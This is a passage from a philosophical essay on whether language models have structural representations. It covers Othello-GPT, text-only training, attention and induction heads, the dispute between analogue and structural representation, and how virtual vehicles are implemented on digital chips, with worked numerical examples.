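These results also limit what we can conclude from success at Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the game's rules are like a grammar, in that they allow some sequences of moves and not others. A model can learn such a system from sequences alone, but this does not settle whether it can learn the causal structure of the physical world from text.

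### What a model trained on text can represent

Even if a language model uses an internal map, the map might represent patterns in text rather than places. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one speaker. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has had no way to connect the signal with one.

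The octopus's memory could mirror relations among things it has never met, but Williams thinks this match alone wouldn't show that the memory represents them, because text itself partly mirrors the world. If people tend to write "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts, a model might rely on a match between its vectors and those patterns of use, and the match with the colours would be a side effect. He therefore asks of any proposed structural representation whether the model's processing is sensitive to the internal relations, and whether the model's success depends on their match with the world.

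To answer the second question, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most keep writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word in human writing.

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to decide between such tasks. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Training on text adjusts a model's weights according to whether it predicted the next word correctly, regardless of whether the text was true. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty, and the ratings guide further changes to the weights. Williams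 concludes that the first stage gives a model the task of predicting probable text, while the second can give it the task of answering truthfully.

The second stage connects a model to the facts less reliably than this suggests, because raters reward what they believe. Raters who had not heard about Kraków would mark "Warsaw" as correct. But people's beliefs about capitals are mostly true, and true because of how the world is. This may be enough to connect the task to the facts, though less reliably than the frog is connected to food.

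The task a model is trained on is not enough to determine what its internal structure represents. A model trained only to predict text might first work out the true capital and then adjust its answer, for example when continuing the speech of a character who is bad at geography. Another model might go straight from a country's name to the city that most often appears with it. Williams proposes to distinguish the two by experiment, using countries where the capital is not the city most often mentioned. For example, writers may well mention Sydney with Australia more often than Canberra, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja.

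A researcher could shift the vectors so that their relations match those between the real capitals more closely, and in a separate trial shift them to fit the patterns of text. If the first change improves performance more, the model relies on the match with the capitals. Better performance means more probable text for a model trained only to predict text, but more accurate answers for a model that has had the second stage of training. Chen and colleagues' experiment does not meet this standard, because they judged models trained only on prediction by whether their answers were true, and they tested no rival structure. Williams concludes that text-only training does not rule out structural representation of the world, but that no experiment he considers has established it.

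Coelho Mollo and Millière argue differently and reach a more positive conclusion. They require that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training have selected it because it carries that information. People who live in the world write the text, so states shaped by it can carry information about coconuts through a long causal chain. People also rely on such chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books.

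Williams sees a difficulty for the first requirement. People often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This objection is strong if the information has to concern what is present when someone writes the word, but weaker for lasting facts, such as the location of Paris, which texts written anywhere can record.

For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning for accurate answers. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in a domain with strict rules. A network predicts legal moves better if its states track the board, so training selects those states because they track it. Othello-GPT therefore supports their view even if its representation of the board is not structural.

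On this account, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to refer to things. Connecting a language model to a robot does not give the model's vectors new contents if another program moves the arms and the model's own states never change as a result. Newer robot models differ because their training combines images and actions and selects internal states that lead to successful movements.

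In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper, Wojciech Kryszak objected that an ordinary controller that keeps a machine at a steady setting would satisfy the same conditions. Engineers also choose its internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Someone could accept that such a device represents in a minimal way, but many philosophers turned to structural representation to exclude cases like this.

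### Structural representations and detectors

A detector, such as the sensor on a garage door, is a mechanism that responds to a particular stimulus and produces an effect. Ramsey's receptors are detectors. Morgan argues that, once both notions are properly explained, every structural representation is also a receptor, and vice versa. Facchin thinks philosophers disagree about this partly because they use "structural representation" for four different things.

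| Type | What matches the target | Relations that matter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural map | one vehicle with many parts | relations among the parts | a map of Europe |
| Structural simulation | states of a computation | steps from one state to the next | the shop's stock program |
| Structural space | all possible states of a graded detector | order among the states | a thermometer |
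| Structural dynamics | a detector's states over time | order in time | a garage-door sensor |

Philosophers usually propose structural maps to explain why something is a representation at all, and structural spaces to explain why it has one content rather than another. Facchin lists four features of a structural map: it resembles its target, its user can exploit the resemblance, it can work when the target is absent, and its user can discover that it is wrong.

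Every working detector has structural dynamics, because it must switch on and off as its target comes and goes. Graded detectors, such as thermometers, also have structural spaces. But no single thermometer reading has parts that match the parts of a temperature, and a thermometer does not compute one reading from another. Facchin concludes that detectors are structural representations in two of the four senses but are neither maps nor simulations.

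Artiga divides the field differently, by adding one requirement at a time and finding a mechanism that satisfies each definition.

| Requirement added | Mechanism that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its vehicles | a cell in a cricket's ear that is on or off |
| The system also uses relations among vehicles | a bee's learned association of yellow with nectar |
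| A component is sensitive to those relations | neurons that fire in step to mark features of one object |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | an insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
| The system can use the vehicles offline, without current input | a rat's place cells |

The cricket's cell fires much faster when it detects a bat's ultrasound. Its two firing rates correspond to the presence and absence of a bat, and the cricket escapes because of this. Artiga supposes that the cell normally fires 50 times as fast when "on" as when "off", and that a drug raises the ratio to 100. If each state still occurs at the right times, the cricket escapes as often as before, so the relation between the two rates makes no difference to its escape.

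He extends the point to cells that respond in degrees. One could explain a light-sensitive cell's success with a list that pairs each firing rate with a light intensity and an effect, without mentioning that higher rates mean brighter light. The argument is weaker for cells whose readers respond similarly to nearby rates, because small errors then have small effects, and scrambling the pairings would remove this advantage.

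Artiga doubts the definitions that do exclude detectors. He argues that detectors also rely on a correspondence, so a correspondence cannot be what makes the rat's cognitive map such a clear case of representation. An added feature may explain this instead, most obviously the ability to plan a route before taking it. The added features also need not occur together. For instance, an animal's internal clock can keep time for days without daylight, yet it is a kind of detector. A definition that combines all these features might therefore fail to pick out a natural kind.

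Facchin's division answers part of this, because it identifies kinds of structural representation that exclude detectors. But it does not explain why the correspondence matters in those kinds. A better answer comes from the errors a system can make. A detector can be wrong about whether its stimulus is present, or about how much of it there is. If the links between a rat's place cells are scrambled, every cell can still fire in the right place while the network is wrong about which places are close together. Offline planning does not explain this error, since the rat can run through sequences just as easily with the wrong links. We can explain it only by saying that relations among the cells stand for relations among places.

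Artiga could still say that this explains the rat's success or failure without explaining why its cells represent anything. But a capacity to be wrong is one of the main things philosophers expect of a representation, and here it comes from the correspondence between relations. His other point is best accepted. Sensitivity to relations can define structural representation, while richness and offline use are properties that such a representation may have or lack.

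By this standard, Othello-GPT's representation of the board could be structural in two ways. If relations among the vehicles for different squares mirror the layout of the board, and later layers use those relations, each activation vector contains a structural map. If the network computes each position from the previous one and the new move, it runs a structural simulation of the game. But a transformer can also compute each position afresh from the whole list of moves, in which case the sequence of positions would match the game even though the network doesn't compute each position from the one before.

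An experiment like the rewiring of the rat could test for the map. Researchers would alter the relations among the vehicles for different squares while making sure that a probe could still read each square's contents correctly. If the network then proposed moves that would be legal only if different squares were neighbours, it would be misrepresenting the board's layout while still representing every disc correctly.

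## Attention: computing with relations between vehicles

Altering the vehicles in Othello-GPT could show whether that one network uses relations among them. Another approach is to examine the architecture for operations that could use such relations in any network of the same design. Attention is a natural candidate because it weights the vectors from other positions by numbers that depend on pairs of vectors. Mallory argues that this operation gives transformers a capacity for structural representation that ordinary recurrent networks lack.

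### One attention head by hand

An attention head has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Multiplying the activation vector xᵢ by each of them gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. If queries and keys contain d numbers each, the score for positions i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

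aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ), oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In a model that predicts the next token, these sums cover only position i and the positions before it.

Suppose the activation vectors for the headline "river bank flooded" are (2, 1) for "river", (1, 1) for "bank" and (1, 2) for "flooded". For simplicity, let W_K and W_V leave every vector unchanged, and let W_Q turn (a, b) into (b, −a). The query for "flooded" is then (2, −1).

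| Position | Key and value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 |
| flooded | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The output is 0.73 × (2, 1) + 0.18 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 2), or about (1.73, 1.09). The network multiplies this output by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector for "flooded", which then also carries information about the river.

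Only differences between scores affect the weights. If all three scores rose by 5, the weights would stay the same. The head therefore responds to how much better one key matches the query than another does.

### What an ordinary recurrent network lacks

Mallory's exploitation requirement calls for an operation that acts on relations among vehicles. In attention, that operation is the dot product of queries and keys. It makes content that was only implicit in the relations between activations available to the rest of the network. A recurrent network keeps only its hidden state, and Mallory says it has no operation for computing relations between embeddings.

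The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state h by the rule

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ),

where W and U are learned matrices and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The rule adds the old state to the new input and never multiplies one input by another.

But addition is enough to compute some relations, so it is too strong to say that an ordinary recurrent network cannot compute relations between embeddings. Suppose that the state and the inputs are single small numbers, so that tanh barely changes them, and that W is −1 and U is 1. If the state starts at zero, it is about x₁ after the first input and about x₂ − x₁, the difference between the two inputs, after the second. With more units, the network could approximate products as well.

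However, the third input brings the state to about x₃ − x₂ + x₁, and the network can no longer compare the first input with the third. A larger state would hold more, but its size is fixed while the text grows. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier position, so at the thousandth token a head computes a thousand scores. Mallory's contrast is more defensible as a claim about access. Attention can compare the current vector with any earlier one, while a recurrent network can use only what its state preserves.

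### A learned relation, not a distance

According to Mallory, the content that attention makes available is encoded in distances between activations. In the headline, the vector for "flooded" is 1.41 away from the vector for "river", 1 away from "bank" and 0 away from itself. The head gives the most weight to "river", the furthest vector, and the least to "flooded" itself. Ranking the vectors by angle instead of distance would give the same order.

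The score also depends on direction, unlike a distance, which is the same both ways. From "flooded" to "river" the product is 3. From "river" to "flooded" it is −3, since the query for "river" is (1, −2) and the key for "flooded" is (1, 2). A model that processes text from left to right would never compute the second product, but one like BERT, which processes the whole text at once, would.

The asymmetry comes from the way the two matrices combine. The product of query and key equals xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K. It is the same in both directions for all vectors only if M is symmetric, which the design does not require. Even a symmetric M need not measure similarity. If M reversed the sign of every vector, for example, the highest scores would go to vectors pointing in opposite directions.

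*Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) argues that modelling language requires asymmetry. A symmetric table of which words occur together cannot distinguish "the river flooded the bank" from "the bank flooded the river", because it doesn't record which word governs which. An asymmetric product of fixed word vectors can't distinguish them either, because the two sentences contain the same words and so produce the same scores. To tell them apart, the vectors must also carry information about position.

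The symmetry of M varies with the training objective. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) defines scores for symmetry and directionality and applies them to open models. It connects symmetry with training that uses context on both sides of a token, as in BERT, and directionality with training to predict the next token. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular head compares vectors by similarity.

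The argument from exploitation still holds after this correction, because it requires only a relation among vehicles, which need not be a distance. The query-key product has an advantage over the distances in the colour experiments, because Newman's problem arises when an observer is free to choose the relation. In attention, the weights fix the relation and the network computes it, although researchers still have to find out what, if anything, it stands for.

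### Attention rewritten as recurrence

Like attention, gated recurrent networks multiply activations computed from one vector by activations computed from another, for instance to control how much of the old state to keep. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) show that networks with linear recurrent layers and such gates can exactly implement linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the products of queries and keys directly as weights. When they trained such networks on simple tasks that require learning a rule from examples in the input, the networks learned the same algorithm that attention uses.

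The equivalence follows from regrouping a sum:

oₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qₜ = Sₜ qₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ.

The term vₜ kₜᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the value with each number in the key. A network can add up these tables as it processes the input and multiply the total by the query at the end. Here are the two procedures for the headline, leaving out the division by √2.

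| | Pair by pair | With a running state |
|---|---|---|
| river | 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3) | add the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) |
| bank | 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) | add the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| flooded | 0 × (1, 2) = (0, 0) | add the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) |
| Last step | add the three results | multiply the rows (6, 5) and (5, 6) by the query (2, −1) |
| Output | (7, 4) | (7, 4) |

Both give the same output for every text, but only the first computes the products 3, 1 and 0. With a running state, the network has no separate vector for "river" by the time it reads "flooded". Some state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, can also be run either way.

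Whether linear attention exploits relations between vectors therefore depends on what counts as exploitation. In both procedures, the output varies with each query-key product. Both exploit the relation if this dependence is enough, but only the pair-by-pair procedure does if an operation must take the related vehicles as its inputs. The second reading fits Shea's condition better, because that condition requires a component sensitive to a relation among vehicles, and no component can compare vehicles that no longer exist separately.

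On either reading, linear attention loses information that softmax attention keeps. After "river" and "bank", the running state has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Two different vectors, (2.12, 1.41) and (0.71, 0), would have produced the same state, so no later query could reveal which two vectors the network had processed. The pair-by-pair version has the same limitation because it computes the same function. Softmax attention does distinguish the two cases, since its output at "flooded" changes from (1.73, 1.09) to (1.67, 1.12) when the other two vectors replace those for "river" and "bank".

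Mallory's contrast therefore holds between softmax attention and networks that compress the text into a fixed-size state. It does not extend to attention and recurrence in general, because a gated recurrent network can use relations between vectors to the same extent as linear attention can.

### What an induction head compares

An operation could act on relations among vehicles even if those relations represent nothing. Induction heads are a good test case because their mechanism is well understood. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021 in two-layer transformers. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, given the text "Rosa Klem wrote to Ada. Rosa", it raises the probability of "Klem".

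The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the vector at the next position. The vector at "Klem" then carries the information that the preceding token was "Rosa". The induction head computes its query at the second "Rosa" from the current token, and its key at "Klem" from the stored information about the preceding token. The two match, so the score is high, and the head copies the name "Klem" to the current position through the value vector.

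A high score from one position to another thus corresponds to a relation between their tokens, in which the first token is the same as the one just before the second. This relation is neither symmetric nor a similarity between "Rosa" and "Klem". The head is sensitive to the relation, and the correspondence explains why it predicts repeated text correctly. The head could also get the relation wrong. If a researcher moved the information about "Rosa" from the vector at "Klem" to the vector at "wrote", we would expect the model to favour "wrote" after the second "Rosa", as if "wrote" had followed the first "Rosa". This is a good case for small-scale structural representation of the text itself.

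The case that the head's relation represents anything beyond the text is much weaker. Copying works in the example because people usually keep their surnames, but induction heads also continue random sequences, such as "heron walnut anchor heron", where success depends only on repetition. If the text mentions Rosa Klem and Rosa Lind, both surnames match the next "Rosa" equally well, and the head's relation does not distinguish the two women. Williams asks whether success depends on a match with the world, and here it clearly does not, because a match with the text is enough.

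Other heads respond to more general patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) studies problems in which a model is given triples such as "cup pen cup" and has to complete a new one, such as "fox tin". The answer is "fox" if the triples follow the rule ABA and "tin" if they follow ABB. The paper distinguishes three types of head that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables such as A and B, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads find the word that variable stands for.

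Representational similarity analysis supported this division. The outputs of the first two types of head mainly reflected a word's role in the pattern, while those of retrieval heads mainly reflected the word itself. These relations are more abstract than "the same token came before", since they hold for words the pattern has never included, but they are still relations among the words of the prompt.

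*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and do the same for numbers and months. These heads may capture a relation that holds outside the text, since Tuesday follows Monday whether or not a text mentions either day. The paper also reports similar abstract representations in models of different sizes and architectures, including features that depend on a number's remainder after division by 10, so that 3, 13 and 23 share a feature.

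But the relevant relation holds between the vector a head receives and the output it produces, and does not come from comparing queries with keys. In Facchin's terms, this is closer to a structural simulation, like the shop's stock program, and a network without attention could do the same. It is also unclear whether the relation stands for the order of the days or the order in which people write the days' names. The same difficulty arose with capitals.

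Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. He takes these contents to concern only the contexts in which words occur. A system of vectors can therefore have a rich relational structure that is entirely about language. Attention alone doesn't change this, because it lets a network use the relations between vectors without determining what the vectors represent.

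### Analogue and structural: a verbal dispute?

Mallory also needs the exploitation requirement to keep structural representation distinct from analogue representation. Maley denies that these are two kinds, so they still disagreed after Mallory accepted homomorphism.

Maley argues that exploitation depends on analogue structure. If a₁ and a₂ represent b₁ and b₂, a mechanism that detects that a₁ is greater than a₂ can infer that b₁ is greater than b₂ only if the mapping preserves order. He also argues that we should distinguish a representation from the computations that act on it. A simple anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head turns and does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight, an aiming device for bombers, represented wind speed by the angle of a dial and fed it into a mechanism with several thousand moving parts. The two devices represent wind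 speed in the same way but perform very different computations. Likewise, a photograph has its structure even if no mechanism ever processes it.

Mallory's reply depends on the difference between medium and format, which attention illustrates well. In Llama 3 8B, an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, while each head's keys have 128, so at least 3,968 dimensions of the vectors make no difference to any one head's keys. Training could arrange the vectors in those dimensions into a perfect map of Europe, and the head would compute the same scores without it. Mallory would call the map a structural representation only if another head responded to exactly those dimensions.

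We can test whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Suppose a network's vectors preserve the order of some quantity, but the network treats each vector as a separate label and never uses the order. Maley would classify the vectors as structural and Mallory would not. But both could accept that the order exists, that the network doesn't use it, and that scrambling it would leave the output unchanged if every later operation were adjusted to the new labels. No experiment would distinguish the two positions, so this part of the dispute is about where to put a boundary. Maley says it doesn't much matter what we call the type.

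Maley also says that the unification is more than terminological, because it lets us apply what we know about analogue representation, such as its resolution and response to noise, to structural representation. This claim could be false, and Maley invites critics to find something that is structural but not analogue. The induction head suggests where to look.

A registrar could tie together the cards of people born in the same town, then find out whether two people share a birthplace by checking whether their cards are in the same bundle. She would be using a relation among the cards that stands for a relation among the people. Neither relation comes in degrees. The definitions of structural representation that Maley quotes from Swoyer and Shea mention relations without requiring magnitudes, so they include the bundles. Maley's account excludes the bundles because it requires magnitudes in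 both the representation and what it represents.

Maley describes a similar contrast between two sensors at a supermarket checkout. One stops the conveyor belt when the nearest item is close enough. Engineers could refine it to register several distances, so it is an analogue representation with very low resolution. The other stops the belt when an item breaks a beam of light, and it can't be refined because the beam is either broken or not. Maley concludes that the beam sensor has no ordering for a system to exploit. That seems right for a device with two states, but it does not carry over to a large collection of vehicles, where a yes-or-no relation between pairs can be very useful, as it is to the registrar.

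He could reply that the bundles are symbolic. That would protect the thesis, but only by restricting "structural" to magnitudes, which would make the dispute one about a word. The results about analogue representation would still not apply to the bundles, which have no resolution to improve. A card that slips into the next bundle may put its owner's birthplace at the other end of the country, whereas a small displacement on Haiku's counting curve should change the count only slightly.

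An idealised induction head resembles the registrar, because it treats two tokens as either the same or different. If noise changed which key matched best, the head would copy a different word, and the error could be large. A real head could be more like the distance sensor and give intermediate scores to tokens that are nearly the same, such as "Rosa" and "Rosas". Its relation would then come in degrees, and Maley could include it. Researchers could test this by measuring the scores for pairs of tokens that differ by varying amounts.

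The disagreement about unused structure is therefore largely verbal, while the one about relations without magnitudes is substantive. For unused structure, Mallory's usage is more convenient when describing trained networks. Like Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's definition, it makes format depend on processing. Its drawback is that the same vectors can be structural for one head and merely analogue for another, so anyone who claims that a network contains a structural representation has to specify which operation uses it.

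## A network run on a digital chip: virtual representation

An attention head multiplies vectors, but the chip it runs on does not contain vectors in the way that a thermometer contains a column of mercury. The chip contains circuits at high or low voltage. The voltages count as binary digits, the digits encode numbers, and the numbers make up the vectors. If an activation vector is a vehicle, it is therefore a virtual one, which exists because other vehicles implement it. Two essays by the philosopher John Haugeland, one on pictures and sentences and one on analogue computers, help to explain how this can work.

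### Recording and representing

Haugeland's *Representational Genera* (1991) compares two broad families of representation, one containing languages and logical notations and the other containing pictures, maps and scale models. According to Martin Roth's summary, *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, the standard account held that a sentence and a picture can have the same content, and that the families differ only in how representations relate to their contents.

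If so, converting one into the other ought to be easy, and a camera seems to do it. When someone photographs a written description of a harbour, the result is a picture from which a reader can recover the whole description. Haugeland replied that the photograph records the description without having its content. It represents a pattern of light and dark, and the camera would have worked just as well on a page of nonsense.

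Genuine translation, he argued, "requires wits", because the translator needs background knowledge to supply what the original representation lacks. A photograph of a crime scene represents how the light varies with the angle of view, but not which objects are in the room. A detective can look at it and write that there is a knife on the table, but only because she knows how knives usually look. Her report leaves out the light, so each representation lacks most of what the other represents.

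Haugeland concluded that the families differ in their contents. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and one of its properties. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only an overall pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, without picking out the object or the property. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

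Part of this depends on what "content" means. In a note added in 1997, Haugeland explained that he meant the thing represented, as the representation presents it. By that standard, the four temperature reports from the harbour town wouldn't strictly share a content, because a column of mercury does not identify a town. One reader of Roth's post objected that a picture and a sentence can refer to the same thing while presenting it differently. Another proposed a continuum from full-size models through photographs, maps and graphs to sentences, with each step preserving less of the object's structure. Both readers would treat the difference between pictures and sentences as one of format.

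The distinction between recording and representing applies to computers, which store pictures as numbers. A scanner turns a photograph into a table of brightness values without understanding what the photograph shows. By Haugeland's reasoning, the table must therefore be a recording of the picture, not a translation of it into something like language. A program can use this recording to display the picture on a screen.

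The essay also aimed to consider whether distributed representation is a third family. In a distributed representation, each content is spread over many units and each unit helps to carry many contents, as with directions in activation space. If families differ in content, this spreading isn't enough to make a new one, since a network could spread the content of a sentence over a thousand units without changing that content. A third family would need contents that only distributed vehicles can carry. Othello-GPT's board and Haiku's character count don't qualify, because a table could carry the board and a dial could carry the count.

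### Simulating an analogue device

Haugeland wrote his other essay, *Analog and Analog* (1981), to examine the claim that a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer as precisely as anyone wants. He defined a digital device by its procedures for writing and reading, which have to succeed completely and practically every time, as when people write and read the letter A. The procedures for an analogue device only come close, and better equipment can reduce the error but never remove it.

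A game of poker shows why complete success matters. White chips are worth 1, red chips 10 and blue chips 100, so a bet of 325 takes three blue, two red and five white. If the players instead used spoonfuls of coloured sand, measured to within 2%, the error in the blue sand could be worth 6, which is more than all the white sand. Combining many parts is useful only if the error in one part cannot outweigh another part, and computers build their virtual vehicles from enormous numbers of parts.

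A digital computer simulates an analogue one by assigning a register, which stores one number, to each of its quantities. It updates the registers in short time steps, using equations that describe how the analogue components affect each other. Lewis's multiplying device is a simple example. Every simulated second, the program subtracts 1 from the first container's register and adds the number in the second container's register to the third's, until the first reaches 0.

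| Seconds | First container | Second container | Third container |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 34 |
| 3 | 0 | 17 | 51 |

Haugeland pointed out that the precision depends mainly on the length of the steps and the number of bits in each register. With two-second steps, the first container would go from 3 grams to 1 and then to −1, and the third would end up with 68 grams. Five-bit registers couldn't store the answer, because the largest number they can hold is 31.

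This method works only because the device has a definite set of parts with definite connections, even though the amounts in them vary smoothly. Haugeland called this second-order digitality, and he thought that some systems lack it, such as the metabolism of rats, which researchers use as an analogue of our own when they test drugs. It involves millions of delicate reactions that depend on one another, and no one can list a set of variables that fully describes its state. Haugeland considered simulating every atom instead to be hopeless in practice. He also considered it irrelevant, because the claim that computers can simulate photographs and amplifiers never depended on atomic physics.

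A neural network meets the condition because its engineers specify every unit, connection and equation. They can also build the network in more than one way. On some experimental analogue chips, an activation is an actual voltage or current, whereas an ordinary digital chip stores a number in its place.

*Analog and Analog* does not use the word "virtual", but its account of the registers best supports the idea of a virtual vehicle. The simulation of Lewis's device has no flowing fluid, but it contains three amounts that rise and fall as the fluid would, and a later step can use the total. *Representational Genera* makes the separate point that a state can preserve everything about a vehicle without having its content. The bits that encode an activation vector for "lake" need not themselves represent anything about lakes.

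### Virtual machines and functional space

Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, asks what sort of things the virtual machines of computer science are. His examples include a window on a computer screen. The window is distinct from the pattern of light on the monitor, because a user can switch off the monitor and go on typing into the window, another window can cover it, and a second monitor can display it without creating a second window. Pollock calls windows and files virtual objects, meaning objects that play a role in the states of a virtual machine, and he stresses that "virtual" does not mean unreal.

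Activation vectors fit this description. While a network runs, the program may copy a vector from one memory to another or split it across several chips, but it is still the vector for the same position and layer. Pollock also distinguishes the copy of a word processor on a disk from the machine that is created when the program starts. Similarly, a network's weights can be stored on a disk for years, but its activation vectors exist only while it runs.

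Pollock cites Daniel Dennett and Aaron Sloman among the philosophers who have used virtual machines to think about minds. Sloman argues that events in a running virtual machine have real effects. For example, a chess program may move its queen because it has detected a threat, even though no circuit in the computer is a queen.

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn came closer to the idea of a virtual vehicle with what he called functional space. In his experiments, people memorised a map of an island and then scanned from one landmark to another in their imagination. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn thought they were using an image that had spatial properties but did not have to be laid out spatially in the brain. He compared it to an array, a grid of cells in a computer's memory, in which distance depends on how the program retrieves and processes the cells.

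Suppose a grid has ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, and the computer stores the cell in row r and column c at address 10r + c. The cells in column 4 of rows 2 and 3 are neighbours on the grid, but their addresses, 24 and 34, are ten apart. The last cell of row 2 and the first cell of row 3 are at opposite edges of the grid, but their addresses, 29 and 30, are adjacent. A program that moves "down" by adding 10 to the address treats the first pair as neighbours and ignores the order of the addresses.

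Zenon Pylyshyn, Kosslyn's main critic, objected that functional space explains very little. Crossing a real island means passing through the places in between, but a program can jump from any cell of an array to any other. It scans cell by cell only if someone wrote it to, so the array doesn't explain why scanning takes longer over longer distances.

This is a serious problem for a theory that can add whatever operations the data require, but less serious for a trained network, because the weights fix the operations and researchers can examine them. Haiku's boundary heads, for instance, apply the same pair of matrices to every count, and no one stipulated this to fit the network's behaviour.

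### From voltages to a map

Müller's *Representation in Digital Systems* describes a computer at a physical level, a syntactic level and one or more symbolic levels. At the syntactic level, physical states count as tokens of types such as 1 and 0. At the symbolic levels, those tokens represent something. A small example needs a few more levels. Suppose a network represents three towns, Ash, Birch and Cole, by vectors that give their distances in kilometres east and north of a harbour. Ash is at (7, 2), Birch at (8, 2) and Cole at (0, 2).

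| Level | Example, from Birch | Relation to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages | 5, 0, 0 and 0 volts | – |
| Bits | 1000 | each voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 |
| Stored number | 8 | the arithmetic circuits treat the bits as a numeral |
| Activation vector | (8, 2) | the network processes the two numbers together |
| Map | Birch is 1 km east of Ash | the network uses differences between vectors |

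The relation between one level and the next varies. A high voltage is an instance of the digit 1, as a mark on paper is an instance of the letter T, and does not represent it. The four digits together represent a number. The vector is made up of its two numbers and does not represent them, and the map consists of several vectors and the relations among them. A network may also use its vectors to simulate further vehicles, which would add levels above these.

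A real voltage is never exactly 0 or 5 volts, so engineers use a detector that switches at about 2.5 volts, as Haugeland describes. The threshold varies from part to part and can drift, but this does no harm because the circuits that produce the signals keep them close to 0 or 5 volts and shielding keeps out interference.

Numbers that are close in value do not always have similar binary codes. In four-digit binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the codes for these neighbouring numbers differ in every digit, while the codes for 8 and 0 (0000) differ in only one.

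| Pair of towns | Eastward distances in binary | Digits that differ | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch | 0111, 1000 | 4 | 1 km |
| Ash, Cole | 0111, 0000 | 3 | 7 km |
| Birch, Cole | 1000, 0000 | 1 | 8 km |

The towns closest together have the least similar bit patterns, and the towns furthest apart have the most similar ones, so ranking distances by similarity would give the reverse order.

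The network still gets the distances right because it subtracts the numbers. To add 1 to 7, which is 0111 in binary, a circuit starts from the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. The carry turns the next two digits to 0 as well and leaves a 1 in the leftmost place, which gives 1000. In an analogue computer, as Maley explains, 29 volts in a single circuit element can stand for 29, and the machine adds two numbers by adding their voltages. The numbers there have the same order as the voltages, whereas in the digital machine their order depends on what the arithmetic circuits do.

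One relation among the bit patterns does match the order of the numbers exactly, and a circuit can use it to compare two numbers. The circuit reads both patterns from the left and stops at the first place where they differ, and the number with a 1 there is larger. But so many relations hold among bit patterns that, as in Newman's argument, some of them will match almost anything. This one differs from the others because the circuits use it. Gray code is another way of writing numbers in binary, in which neighbours differ in only one digit, so that 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. A chip that used Gray code would need different circuits, but with the right ones it would compute the same distances between the towns.

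Activations in real networks usually include fractions and negative numbers, but the mismatch remains. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the codes for 1 and 0.996 differ in eight bits, while those for 1 and −1 differ in only one.

This mismatch limits one advantage of analogue representation, its tolerance of noise. On a digital chip, a small change in voltage usually has no effect, but a larger one flips a bit, which can change the number by any amount. Flipping one bit in bfloat16 can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the arrangement of Haiku's counting curve protects it against noise, it protects only against disturbances in the numbers themselves, such as rounding errors or interference from other contents in the same vector.

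The levels also make it harder to classify the curve as analogue. Distance along the curve grows with the count, but no voltage or other simple physical magnitude on the chip does, so the curve is analogue only if virtual magnitudes are allowed. If Maley's definition requires a physical magnitude, like the 29 volts in his example, then everything in a network on a digital chip is digital, and the definition can't distinguish the counting curve from a list of arbitrary labels. Allowing virtual magnitudes is better for describing networks, because the difference between the curve and such a list affects how the network computes.

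### Simulating a vehicle and describing one

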